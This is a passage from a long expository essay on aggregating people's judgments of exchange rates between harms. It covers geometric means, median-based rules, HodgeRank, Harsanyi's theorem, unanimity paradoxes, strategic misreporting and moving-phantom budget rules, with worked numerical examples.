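| Contestant's mean past score | 62.5% | 55.1% | 78.8% | 64.3% |
| Borda (points for each placing) | 62.9% | 64.3% | 74.5% | 64.3% |
| Kemeny–Young (fewest reversed results) | 55.6% | 66.0% | 72.2% | 64.0% |
| Matrix factorisation | 66.6% | 64.6% | 79.4% | 65.8% |

Matrix factorisation estimates one number for each contestant and one for each contest, and multiplies them to predict a score. It did about as well as the two distance methods, though Xu and colleagues find its numbers harder to interpret. The difference in performance between the distance methods and past averages was largest in Formula 1. A driver's average time depends heavily on which circuits they drove, and comparing drivers within each race removes that effect.

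The methods were much worse at predicting margins. In chess and Formula 1, the average error of the two distance methods was only 2% to 4% smaller than if they had predicted a tie every time. In the best of the four datasets, their error was a little over half that of always predicting a tie. This is a concern for exchange rates, where the size of the difference matters more than the order.

In another test, Xu and colleagues added the Formula 1 drivers who had failed to finish, with a penalty of 1,000 seconds for each missing lap. Accuracy was 62.4% with absolute differences and 57.3% with squared ones. Extreme values distort squared differences here, just as extreme answers distort the geometric mean.

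Races support using indirect comparisons when every result partly reflects a stable quantity, such as a runner's speed. They don't help much in deciding whether a group should let opinions on deforestation change its exchange rate between gasoline and trash, because no later event can show that the changed rate was right. The closest available test would be to hide some of people's answers and predict them from the rest. Accurate predictions would show that a single set of weights describes people's opinions well, but not that the group should adopt those weights.

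### Separating contradictions from disagreement

Any method here will produce weights, even from answers that no weights fit well. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* proposes measuring the fit by splitting the logarithms of a group's rates into a consistent part and a part that goes round in cycles. This approach is now known as HodgeRank. The consistent part is the least-squares fit, and the cycles are whatever is left over. For the inconsistent forest medians of 200, 2 and 300, the split is:

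| Rate | Logarithm of the median | Consistent part | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acre to gallons | 2.301 | 2.259 | 0.042 |
| Gallon to bags | 0.301 | 0.259 | 0.042 |
| Bag to acres | −2.477 | −2.519 | 0.042 |
| Sum round the loop | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |

The consistent part gives rates of 182, 1.82 and 330. The cycle is the same on every pair, so each median is about 10% away from its consistent value. If some pairs have no answers, some contradictions can appear only in loops of four or more quantities. The method separates these from contradictions within triangles.

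The paper calls the size of the cycles a "certificate of reliability" for the scores. It tests the idea on Netflix ratings of six films. In two triangles, the contradiction was large enough to outweigh the difference between two films' scores. Both triangles included *Witness* and *October Sky*, and different methods ranked those two films in different orders. A group setting exchange rates could use the same check to find the comparisons that need more discussion.

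The paper summarises the fit as the sum of the squared cycles divided by the sum of the squared logarithms of the original rates. This ratio is unsuitable for exchange rates because it depends on the units. For the forest medians, it is 0.05% when forest is measured in acres and 0.17% in square metres. The 10% adjustment to each rate is the same in both cases, so it is the better figure to report.

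People can disagree even when cycles are small, because the method starts from rates that the group has already combined. If the forest voters combine their rates using geometric means, there are no cycles, but their individual answers for each pair still differ by a factor of three.

The logarithmic distance rule can measure both problems together. In the forest example, making the medians consistent raises the product of factors from 27 to 36. On a logarithmic scale, 92% of the total comes from people disagreeing about individual pairs and 8% from making the rates consistent. These shares don't depend on the units people use.

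## Can the group's rates overrule a judgment that everyone shares?

A group's rates can be consistent and still contradict a judgment that every member shares. Both the geometric mean and the logarithmic distance rule can violate unanimity on options, which requires the group's rates to rank one whole option above another whenever every member does. An option is a list of amounts, such as a road project that clears 3 acres, uses 500 gallons and creates 80 bags of trash. With constant rates, each person's score for an option's harm is a weighted sum of these amounts.

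If every member has consistent rates, both rules preserve a unanimous judgment when the choice is between an amount of one harm and an amount of another, or when one option contains more of every harm. Conflicts arise when an option combines several harms, because rates multiply along a chain but the harms within an option add up.

### Two constructed cases

In an invented example, a group of two people weighs harms A, B and C. One person thinks B is four times as bad as either A or C, and the other thinks A is four times as bad as either B or C.

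| | A | B | C | One A plus one B, in units of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Geometric mean | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Suppose the group must choose between a project that causes one A and one B and a project that causes 4.5 C. Both people score the harm from the first project at 5 and from the second at 4.5, so both prefer the second. The group's weights give harm scores of 4 and 4.5, so the group chooses the first.

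The gap grows as the two people disagree more about each harm. If they differed by a factor of 2 on each harm instead of 4, they would both put the pair of harms at 3 C and the group would put it at 2.83 C. With a factor of 100, they would put it at 101 C and the group at 20 C. When a mixture of harms is compared with a single harm, the geometric mean can only understate the mixture, so projects that spread their damage over several harms look better than they should.

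The group could also ask directly how many units of C are as bad as one A and one B together. Both people would answer 5, so the geometric mean would also be 5. The result depends on whether the group asks about the project or about its parts. The product condition does not prevent this, because it covers only rates between single quantities.

The logarithmic distance rule fails in a similar way. Add a harm D and a third person:

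| | A | B | D | C | One each of A, B and D, in units of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Logarithmic distance rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

For each of the six pairs, the median rate is 1. For example, the three people put A at 4, 1/4 and 1 times as bad as B. The medians are consistent, so the rule uses them as the group's rates. By those rates, a mixture of one A, one B and one D is only as bad as 3 C, and so less bad than 4 C, even though everyone thinks it is worse than 4 C. The geometric mean does a little better here. It puts A, B and D at 1.59 C each and the mixture at 4.76 C. That makes the mixture worse than 4 C, as everyone thinks, but less bad than 5 C, which everyone thinks it is worse than.

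A court can produce the same pattern. *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring 2005) gives an example in which a defendant owes damages only if there was a duty of care, the defendant was negligent, and the negligence caused the damage. Each of three judges rejects a different one of these points, so all three would deny damages. But two of the three judges accept each point, so a panel that votes point by point awards damages. Nehring proves that for many kinds of decision, no better voting rule can fix this. If a decision depends on at least five points, and no single point is necessary or sufficient for it, every rule that settles the points separately can overrule a unanimous verdict, unless one person decides everything.

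Practitioners of the Analytic Hierarchy Process found this problem in 1994. Forman and Peniwati illustrate it with three people who compare two options on three equally important criteria. On the first criterion, which is the earlier example, one person's extreme answer in favour of option 1 overrules two people who prefer option 2. The same happens on the second criterion, but a different person holds the extreme view. On the third, everyone thinks option 2 is 9 times as good. Each person's own total favours option 2, but when the group takes the geometric mean of the judgments on each criterion, option 1 wins by about 0.53 to 0.47.

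### Which weights respect unanimity?

With additive scores, unanimity on options holds exactly when the group's weight vector is a weighted sum of the members' weight vectors,

w_group = λ₁w₁ + λ₂w₂ + … + λₙwₙ,

where no λ is negative and at least one is positive. If the group must also follow a verdict that some members hold and the rest are indifferent about, all the λs can be positive.

Such a sum is enough because the difference between two options in the group's scores is then the same weighted sum of the differences in the members' scores. If every member's difference is positive, so is the group's. Conversely, Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, implies that if the group's weights are not such a sum, everyone ranks some pair of options one way and the group ranks it the other way.

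In the two-person case, if a weighted sum gives C a weight of 1, its weights for A and B add up to 5. The geometric mean's weights for A and B add up to 4, so no choice of λs can produce them.

Giving people unequal influence doesn't fix the geometric mean. Suppose one person has exponent θ and holds the views of person 1, while everyone else holds the views of person 2. The group then puts A at 4^(1−θ) and B at 4^θ. These add up to 5 only if θ is 0 or 1, and to less than 5 if θ is in between. The same argument applies to each member, so every exponent must be 0 or 1. A continuous rule that settles each pair separately, gives consistent rates and respects unanimity on options must therefore let one person set all the rates.

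For the forest voters in the earlier examples, the geometric-mean rates of 182, 1.82 and 330 happen to be a mix of the voters' own weights. With a bag of trash as the unit, the mix is 37% of voter 1's weights, 41% of voter 2's and 22% of voter 3's. All the tied results of the logarithmic distance rule are also mixes of their weights, so neither rule can overrule a judgment that all three voters share.

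A small committee's rates are more likely to overrule a shared judgment. With fewer people than quantities, the weighted sums cover only a thin slice of the possible weight vectors, and the geometric mean almost always falls outside it. Five people who compare ten harms will nearly always share some verdict that their group's rates contradict, although it may concern a mixture of harms that nobody would ever propose. Large groups are rarely unanimous. If a third person joins the two-person case and weighs all three harms equally, that person thinks one A plus one B is only as bad as 2 C, so the verdict against the first project is no longer unanimous.

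### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved the best-known version of this result for a different purpose. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, wanted to show that a society should judge outcomes by adding up people's utilities. He assumed the following:

1. Each person's preferences between lotteries follow expected utility theory. This means that one can give every outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility, weighted by the probabilities.
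2. The preferences of society, or of a moral observer who judges on its behalf, follow the same theory.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

Society's utility is therefore a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant. Premise 3 covers only indifference, so some weights could be zero or negative. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses a stronger premise, which also requires society to prefer a lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody. This makes every weight positive.

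The proof shows why the values are added. Suppose a coin toss decides whether both Ann and Bob receive a benefit or neither does. In a second lottery, Ann receives it on heads and Bob on tails. Each has a 50% chance of benefiting in either lottery, so if they care only about their own benefits, both are indifferent between the lotteries, and society must be too. If society gives the outcome with no benefits a value of 0, the value of benefiting both must equal the value of benefiting Ann alone plus the value of benefiting Bob alone.

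This argument assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. Harsanyi relied on that assumption in 1955 but did not state it until 1992. Other mathematicians have proved his original theorem without it, though the weights may then not be unique.

With exchange rates, the argument doesn't need lotteries, because constant rates already make harm proportional to the amounts. Halving the amount of a harm makes it half as bad, just as halving the chance of an outcome halves its contribution to expected utility. Premises 1 and 2 become the assumption that each person and the group score options with fixed weights, and premise 3 becomes unanimity on options. The conclusion has the same form, but it is about weight vectors, which describe people's opinions about harm to society, rather than Harsanyi's utilities, which describe how good an outcome is for each person.

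The economist Amartya Sen objected that adding up utilities is not the same as adding up well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this by setting utility equal to the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a higher total utility than one person with 10 and another with none, although total well-being is the same. Sen's objection does not affect the algebra, but it weakens Harsanyi's case for utilitarianism. For exchange rates, the more pressing problem is that the theorem does not determine how large each person's weight should be.

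### Choosing a scale

Averaging people's weight vectors is the obvious way to respect unanimity, but the result depends on the scale chosen for each person, because a weight vector is fixed only up to a common factor. With C as the common unit, the two people's weights are (1, 4, 1) and (4, 1, 1), and the average is (2.5, 2.5, 1). With A as the unit, they are (1, 4, 1) and (1, 0.25, 0.25), and the average is (1, 2.125, 0.625). A and B are equally bad under the first average, but B is more than twice as bad as A under the second.

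| How the group scales each person's weights | A, in units of C | B, in units of C | A plus B, in units of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C has weight 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| A has weight 1 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 5 |
| B has weight 1 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 5 |
| The weights add up to 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| The weights add up to 1, with A counted in units a tenth as large | 3.04 | 1.96 | 5 |

Every row is consistent with the shared judgment about one A plus one B, but the rows differ in how much each person counts. Using A instead of C as the unit divides all of person 2's weights by 4, which has the same effect as keeping C as the unit and counting person 1 four times.

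A common unit gives more influence to people who consider that unit unimportant, because their weights for everything else are larger. Suppose a third person thinks C is almost harmless and gives weights of (1000, 1000, 1). With C as the unit, the average becomes (335, 335, 1), almost entirely because of that person. Money, which is often the common unit in practice, has the same defect, because people to whom a dollar matters little can name high prices for everything else.

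Making each person's weights add up to 1 in effect uses a bundle with one unit of every quantity as the common unit. This looks more neutral because it doesn't single out any quantity, but the result changes if someone counts A in smaller units. Adding a quantity can also change the rate between two others, as in the earlier Belton and Gear example. A group could instead define the bundle in physical amounts, such as a country's total of each harm last year. The measuring units then no longer matter, but someone still has to choose the bundle.

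Scaling each person's weights so that they multiply to 1 also removes the effect of units, because a change of units multiplies everyone's product by the same factor. For the forest votes, which happen to be symmetrical, this method gives the same rates as the geometric mean. But it still gives extreme views extra influence. If someone cuts one of three weights to a thousandth, rescaling multiplies their other two weights by ten. Splitting forest into pine and oak would also change everyone's scale.

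Another approach is to give everyone's scores equal variance. The group lists possible projects, calculates each person's harm score for each one, and divides each person's weights by the standard deviation of their scores. The result then doesn't depend on the choice of unit, but it does depend on which projects are listed. If the projects differ only in the amount of A, person 2's scores vary four times as much as person 1's, and the result is the same as using A as the unit. Equal variance also treats someone who sees little difference between the projects as if they cared as much as someone who thinks one of them would be a disaster. Exchange rates can't be used to distinguish these two people, because they contain only ratios.

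Work on training AI systems uses how people choose to set the scale of their utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify learning the average of people's utilities. It assumes that everyone's choices contain the same amount of random noise, and it measures each person's utilities against that noise. Someone who almost always picks the same answer therefore counts as having a strong preference, but that person may just be careful and not care much about the outcome.

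Harsanyi's original setting offers a less arbitrary solution. If we can compare people's levels of well-being, swapping two people's levels should make an outcome neither better nor worse. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that this condition puts everyone on the same utility scale. Opinions about trash and gasoline have no levels to swap, so the argument does not apply to them. The philosopher John Broome holds a different view, summarised by Nebel, that we are already comparing people when we judge whether one person's benefit counts for more than another's. On that view, choosing the scale is part of the moral decision about how much each person's view counts, and no formula can settle it in advance.

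A group can avoid choosing a scale by taking the geometric mean of people's scores for each whole option. This is one of the methods that Forman and Peniwati recommend when members act in their own right. If everyone scores one option above another, its group score is also higher, and rescaling one person's weights doesn't affect the comparison. But the group then has no single set of weights. In the two-person case, one A is as bad as 2 C and one B is as bad as 2 C, but together they are as bad as 5 C. If the group taxed harm at $1 per C, a company would owe $5 for causing both A and B in one project, but only $4 if it split the project in two.

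### Agreement for opposite reasons

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin argued that some unanimous judgments do not deserve protection. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997), he called agreement on a conclusion for conflicting reasons "spurious unanimity". In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbour. One group wants it because they expect it to end the country's old way of life. The other group wants to keep that way of life, and expects the bridge to add a little convenience without changing how they live.

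Suppose the first group thinks the old way of life has an 80% chance of disappearing, and the second group thinks the chance is 20%. Each group then sees an 80% chance of the outcome it prefers. An observer who gives both groups' beliefs and wishes equal weight would put the chance of each outcome at 50%. The two wishes would then cancel, leaving no case for the bridge.

Mongin argues that an observer who ranks options on people's behalf needs reasons, that a bare preference is not a reason, and that the observer may use only the reasons people actually have. If those reasons conflict, they support no ranking until the observer has a way to settle the conflict. He applies this even when everyone knows the consequences. In a second version of the bridge example, the bridge is certain to end the old way of life and to make the poor better off. One group wants only the first effect and the other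 wants only the second, but each thinks the effect it wants outweighs the one it dislikes.

The two-person case resembles this version because person 1 objects to the first project mainly because of B, and person 2 mainly because of A. On Mongin's view, the group doesn't have to accept their shared judgment that the project is worse than 4.5 C.

Impossibility theorems strengthen the argument. When people disagree about both probabilities and values, a group that follows expected utility theory and respects every unanimous preference must let one person dictate its probabilities or its values. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider class of preferences. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces such results to spurious unanimity, in which people share a preference only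 because two disagreements cancel out. Mongin showed that the conflict disappears if the group has to respect a unanimous preference only when people agree on both the probabilities and the values. In the two-person case, the cancelling disagreements about A and B likewise rule out every geometric mean except dictatorship.

Unanimity can also mislead when each person knows something the others don't. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn with very few white balls, and each sees only their own. Both draw white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each thinks the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. An observer who hears both opinions can work out that both balls are white, so the number is even.

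### When should a shared verdict bind?

Mongin's argument is not enough to defend the geometric mean. He himself says that spurious unanimity does not commit the observer to the opposite conclusion. If the unanimity is spurious, the group can look for another way to decide, but it does not follow that one A plus one B is only as bad as 4 C.

The argument may also dismiss too many unanimous verdicts. In the second bridge example, each group sees as a benefit what the other sees as a drawback, but in the two-person case both people think A and B are harmful and disagree only about how harmful. If any difference in weights makes agreement spurious, then in almost every real group the only unanimous verdicts left to protect are those that follow from comparisons everyone shares, such as a verdict against an option that has more of every harm. The two rules already preserve that verdict.

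Nehring suggests that the answer depends on whose interests are at stake. He describes two partners who share the profits of an investment that pays off only if two independent events both happen. One partner gives the first event a 90% chance and the second 10%, and the other partner reverses these numbers. Both therefore give the investment a 9% chance of success, but it needs more than 10% to be worthwhile. Averaging their probabilities gives 50% for each event and 25% for both, so the group would invest even though both partners expect to lose money. In this case the geometric mean would preserve their shared 9%, because it gives 30% for each event and 30% of 30% is 9%.

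Nehring thinks the partners' unanimous refusal should stand because the money is their own. To overrule it, someone would have to tell both of them that they are wrong about their own interests. Even if they are wrong, they arguably have the right to make their own mistakes. If the two people are instead trustees investing for a child, their preferences don't count in themselves, and their opinions matter only as information. If all of that information lies in their opinions about the two events, their agreement on the product adds nothing to it, and the group may reasonably invest. Nehring admits it is odd that either trustee acting alone would still be right to refuse.

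For the Analytic Hierarchy Process, Forman and Peniwati similarly consider unanimity irrelevant when members give up their own preferences and act as one body, but not when each member acts on their own values. Van Den Honert and Lootsma, in *Group preference aggregation in the multiplicative AHP*, attribute the reversals to how the method models a group decision, and question whether unanimity should be required.

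Exchange rates between harms can fall on either side of Nehring's line. If the members of a fishing cooperative set rates for damage that only they will suffer, a rule that overrules all of them is hard to defend, and they have good reason to average their weights and argue openly about the scale. If a panel of experts estimates the harm that several pollutants do to other people, the geometric mean may be the better choice. One expert may have overestimated A and underestimated B while the other did the reverse, so their agreement on a total of 5 is weak evidence that 5 is right. Their agreement is more informative if they also have direct evidence about the combined harm, such as illness rates in towns exposed to both pollutants, because it then reflects information that their separate rates leave out.

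## Can voters, or whoever sets the questions, manipulate the result?

Under most rules for combining rates, some voters can bring the group's rates closer to what they want by answering dishonestly. Whoever chooses the questions or the voters can also change the result without anyone lying.

A rule is truthful, or "strategyproof" to economists, if no voter can get a result they prefer by answering dishonestly, whatever the others answer. Whether a rule is truthful depends partly on what voters want, because a dishonest answer that harms someone who cares about every rate may help someone who cares about only one.

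On a single pair, voters with single-peaked preferences can't gain by misreporting their exchange rate if the result is the median, but they can if it is the geometric mean. If three people put a gallon of gasoline at 1, 2 and 32 bags of trash, the geometric mean is 4. The person who thinks 2 is right can get that result by answering 0.25, because the cube root of 1 × 0.25 × 32 is 2.

The other two can exaggerate as well. Suppose answers must lie between 0.01 and 100, and people keep adjusting theirs until nobody can gain from another change. The first person ends up answering 0.01, the second 8 and the third 100, so the result is 2. If the lowest permitted answer is raised from 0.01 to 1, they end up answering 1, 1 and 100, and the result is 4.64. Whoever sets the limits can therefore more than double the result without anyone's opinion changing.

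### Three or more quantities

Conitzer and colleagues left open whether voters can gain by misreporting their exchange rates under the logarithmic distance rule. Small examples show that they sometimes can. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, noted that nobody had yet analysed incentives to misreport under rules for combining exchange rates, and there still seems to be no general analysis.

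In the forest votes, suppose the group breaks ties by choosing the highest rate from acres to gallons, and then the highest rate from gallons to bags. With honest answers, an acre is as bad as 200 gallons of gasoline or 400 bags of trash. Voter 3 thinks an acre is as bad as 200 gallons or 600 bags, but cares only about the rate for trash. If voter 3 claims that an acre is as bad as 300 gallons or 900 bags, the result becomes 300 gallons or 600 bags, so the false answer about gasoline produces the rate for trash that voter 3 wanted.

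A voter who cares about every rate can also gain. Suppose voters measure their dissatisfaction as the rule does, by multiplying together the factors by which the group's rates differ from their own. In this constructed example, three voters with consistent rates compare four harms:

| Weights | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
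| Group, if everyone is honest | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group, if voter 1 claims all four are equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neither result is a tie. Voter 1's factors multiply to 128 under the honest result and to 64 after the lie. Claiming that all four harms are equal works because it makes all three of voter 1's answers about A favor a lower weight for A. In the honest answers, voter 1 rates A half as bad as B, as bad as C and twice as bad as D. Since the group treats B, C and D as equal, the first two answers favor a lower weight for A, but the third supports its existing weight of 2.

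The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that reverses the fewest of voters' pairwise preferences. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) reports that with up to three candidates, no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule. It also proves that with four or more candidates, any rule that treats voters equally and adopts a ranking whenever they all share it will sometimes let a voter gain by misreporting.

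*Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2024) summarises an older theorem by Lin Zhou. If the possible results vary in at least two dimensions, and voters may have any continuous, convex preferences (roughly, they like compromises between good results), then the only rule under which no voter can gain by lying is dictatorship, where one voter decides the result. Consistent rates for three or more quantities vary in at least two dimensions, so any other rule can prevent gains from lying only if voters' preferences are restricted further.

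If voters' preferences are narrower, a group can use the repair described earlier, taking medians on just enough pairs to link all the quantities. Voters who care about each of those rates separately can't gain by lying, but voters who care about a derived rate sometimes can. Suppose the group asks about acres in gallons and gallons in bags, and the medians are 200 and 2, so an acre equals 400 bags. Voter 2 thinks an acre is as bad as 300 gallons or 300 bags. By answering 150 gallons instead of 300, voter 2 lowers the first median to 150, which makes an acre equal 300 bags.

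### Moving-phantom rules

The closest positive result comes from public budgeting, where each voter proposes how to divide a budget and the shares must add up to 1. With only two projects, the problem has one dimension. For that case, the economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 which rules are truthful, treat voters equally and respond continuously to their answers. Each rule adds fixed answers, called phantoms, to the voters' answers and takes the median of them all, using one more phantom than there are voters.

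With three or more projects, the medians of voters' proposed shares usually don't add up to 100%. Rescaling them fixes the sum but gives people a reason to lie. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (2025), which examines voting rules for grants on the Optimism blockchain network, gives an example in which a voter wants the first of three projects to receive 57% but reports 60%, 20% and 20%. The false report reduces the total difference between the result and the voter's true proposal from 12.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

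Freeman and colleagues instead let the phantoms move. All of them start at 0 and rise until the medians add up to 1. In their best-known rule, called independent markets, the phantoms stay evenly spaced as they rise. In one of their examples, three voters propose (0, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1):

| Phantoms | Median, project 1 | Median, project 2 | Median, project 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
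| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The phantoms stop at the second row, so the projects receive 40%, 40% and 20%. For the first project, the rule takes the median of the three proposals (0, 0.5 and 0.9) and the four phantoms (0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6), which is 0.4.

The proof of truthfulness splits the effect of a lie into two steps. First, with the phantoms held fixed, the lie can only leave each project's median unchanged or push it away from the voter's ideal share. The medians may then no longer add up to 1, so in the second step the phantoms move until they do. This can bring some shares back towards the voter's ideal, but the total change is never larger than the total change in the first step.

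This proof assumes that voters judge a result by adding up the absolute differences between its shares and their ideal shares. A voter whose ideal is 10%, 40% and 50% would then find 0%, 45% and 55% exactly as good as 20%, 35% and 45%. Brandt and colleagues object that this measure doesn't reflect the complete loss of a project's funding.

Truthfulness also has drawbacks in budgeting itself. If one person proposes (0.8, 0.2, 0) and another proposes (0.8, 0, 0.2), the independent markets rule returns (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), although both would prefer (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Another moving-phantom rule, which minimises the total difference from everyone's proposals, avoids this problem but can ignore large minorities. If 100 people want to spend everything on one project and 99 on another, the first project gets the whole budget.

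Brandt and colleagues prove that, with at least three voters and three projects, no truthful rule can both avoid waste and divide the budget proportionally when each voter wants to fund only one project. De Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, found truthful rules that aren't moving phantoms. But they also proved that every truthful rule that is continuous and treats voters and projects equally can be just as unfair, measured by distance from the average proposal, as the best moving-phantom rules known for three projects.

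### Reading shares as exchange rates

A weight vector scaled to add up to 1 has the same form as a budget proposal, so a group could use a moving-phantom rule to set its exchange rates. The results would always be consistent, but they could contradict a rate that everyone agrees on. Suppose one person gives harms A, B and C weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. Both think A is twice as bad as B. The independent markets rule, for example, returns weights of 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35, which make A only about 1.17 times as bad as B.

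The result also depends on units. If the group measures C in units one seventh as large and rescales everyone's weights, the rule returns 0.5 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.25 for C. A is now twice as bad as B, although only the unit for C has changed. A share of 0 also causes a problem, because it leads to exchange rates of zero or infinity.

Voters who care about exchange rates are also likely to judge results by ratios, and they may gain by misreporting their ideal shares under independent markets. Brandt and colleagues consider people who divide each share in the result by their own ideal share and judge the result by the smallest ratio. In the earlier budget example, the person who wants (0.8, 0.2, 0) can raise their smallest ratio from 0.75 to 0.775 by reporting (0.82, 0.18, 0).

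For such voters, Brandt and colleagues recommend the Nash product rule, which maximises the product of everyone's smallest ratios. These voters can't gain by misreporting their answers, even if they coordinate, and no other result would make one of them better off without making another worse off. In the example with three harms, the rule keeps A twice as bad as B, but its result still depends on the unit used for C. It makes A as bad as 0.67 of C's original unit if the group uses that unit, and 0.29 of the original unit if the group uses the smaller one.

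With three quantities, a group can also apply moving phantoms to the logarithms of rates rather than to shares. The proof of truthfulness requires only that the numbers have a fixed sum, and the logarithms of consistent rates around a loop, from acres to gallons to bags and back to acres, add up to 0. In general the result can depend on units, because changing units shifts people's answers but not the phantoms. The logarithmic distance rule is a special case that doesn't depend on units. With the tie-break used above, it is a moving-phantom rule in which only one phantom moves at a time, on one rate at a time, so it is truthful for voters who judge results by multiplying the factors for all three rates.

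Breaking ties by choosing the result with the smallest squared differences seemed more principled, but it gives voter 3 a reason to lie. If voter 3 exaggerates both answers about trash tenfold, as in the earlier example, the group's rates move to 200, 2 and 400, and the product of voter 3's factors falls from 3.30 to 2.25. The weakness of the truthful tie-break is that whoever decides which rate comes first can change the result. Putting the rate from bags to acres first would make an acre as bad as 300 bags instead of 400.

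With four quantities, several loops overlap and there is no single sum to hold fixed. The logarithmic distance rule is then no longer truthful, as the example with harms A to D shows.

### Splitting a quantity into parts

Even if every voter is honest, the person who writes the questions can influence the result. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to compare the effects of activities than the activities themselves, for example the carbon dioxide from gasoline with the methane from a landfill. Breaking activities into their effects may lead to better-reasoned answers, but it can also change the result.

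In Conitzer and colleagues' example, everyone agrees that a unit of gasoline adds one unit to global warming and one unit to energy dependence. The voters value these effects in units of trash:

| Voter | Warming | Energy dependence | Gasoline as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The medians for the two effects make gasoline as bad as 1 + 1 = 2 units of trash, but the median for gasoline as a whole is 3. If the tax on a unit of trash is $1, the tax on gasoline is therefore $2 if the survey asks about each effect separately and $3 if it asks about gasoline as a whole. An official who has seen a pilot survey could choose the version that gives the tax they prefer, even if everyone answers honestly.

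Splitting can also raise the result. If the three voters instead value the two effects at (2, 2), (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), the medians for the two effects add up to 4, but the median of the voters' totals is 2.5.

If everyone answers in units of trash, splitting gasoline doesn't change the arithmetic mean, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. In the original example, it is 2.67 either way. But voters can shift the arithmetic mean by exaggerating, so a group that switches to it from the median to stop the question-setter gives its voters a reason to lie. Exaggeration also shifts the geometric mean, and splitting gasoline changes it from 2.62 to 2.52.

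Fixing the list of effects before anyone votes would stop an official from choosing it after seeing the answers, but the list might omit something that matters to some voters. Conitzer and colleagues consider letting participants nominate effects. That would require a procedure to remove duplicates and limit the list's length, and whoever ran it would have some of the same influence. A group could also ask about both the parts and the whole, and treat a large gap between the answers as a reason for more discussion. Whoever chooses which activities to include has similar influence, because adding a quantity can change the rate between two others under the logarithmic distance rule.

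### Who answers, and how many times

An organiser can also change the result by choosing the voters. *Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP* (Kułakowski, Szybowski and colleagues, 2023) describes six experts who all prefer option 1 to option 2. Their combined answers make option 1 about 1.20 times as good as option 2. The organiser then adds two experts who strongly favour option 2, and with the geometric mean option 1 becomes 0.80 times as good. The median would still have favoured option 1, because the middle two of the eight direct answers on that pair are 1.05 and 1.15.

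Kułakowski and colleagues propose giving less weight to experts whose answers are far from the group's, or whose answers contradict each other more than average. The group's rates can stay consistent as long as each expert has the same weight on every pair. But the test of distance from the group also penalises an honest expert with an unusual opinion, who may be the only one who is right. The test for contradictions relies on liars contradicting themselves. Kułakowski and colleagues expect this when there are many options, little time and questions in random order, but they concede that someone can be perfectly consistent and completely dishonest. A liar can pass the test for contradictions by deciding in advance how much each option is worth and basing every answer on those values.

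Sometimes different groups have good reasons to set different rates. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a person who trusts their friends' ethical judgment and uses the median of the friends' answers as a guide. That may suit private decisions, but it brings back some of the coordination problems that a shared rate would solve. A rate used to set a tax has to apply to everyone, so choosing who votes on it is itself a political decision.

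Online, one person can answer under several names, and the median only partly protects against this. If three people put a gallon at 1, 2 and 3 bags, the person who answered 3 can open two more accounts and raise the median from 2 to 3. The median of a larger group is harder to move. If someone adds 100 false accounts with very high answers to 1,000 honest ones, the median moves only to about the 55th percentile of the honest answers. That change may be small if the honest answers cluster closely, and large if they split into two distant groups of similar size. With the geometric mean, 100 false answers that are each 1,000 times the honest mean would raise the result by about 87%.

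Conitzer and colleagues mention two defences: making extra accounts hard to obtain, and looking for suspicious patterns in the network of connections between users. Requiring more time or effort for each account may also discourage honest participants, while a company facing a large tax might willingly make that effort. Checking everyone's identity is more direct, but it means giving up anonymity.

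### Unequal knowledge

Even honest people with one vote each may know very different amounts, and the median counts an informed answer and a guess equally. A forester, for example, may know what clearing an acre does to a watershed but have no idea what happens in a landfill.

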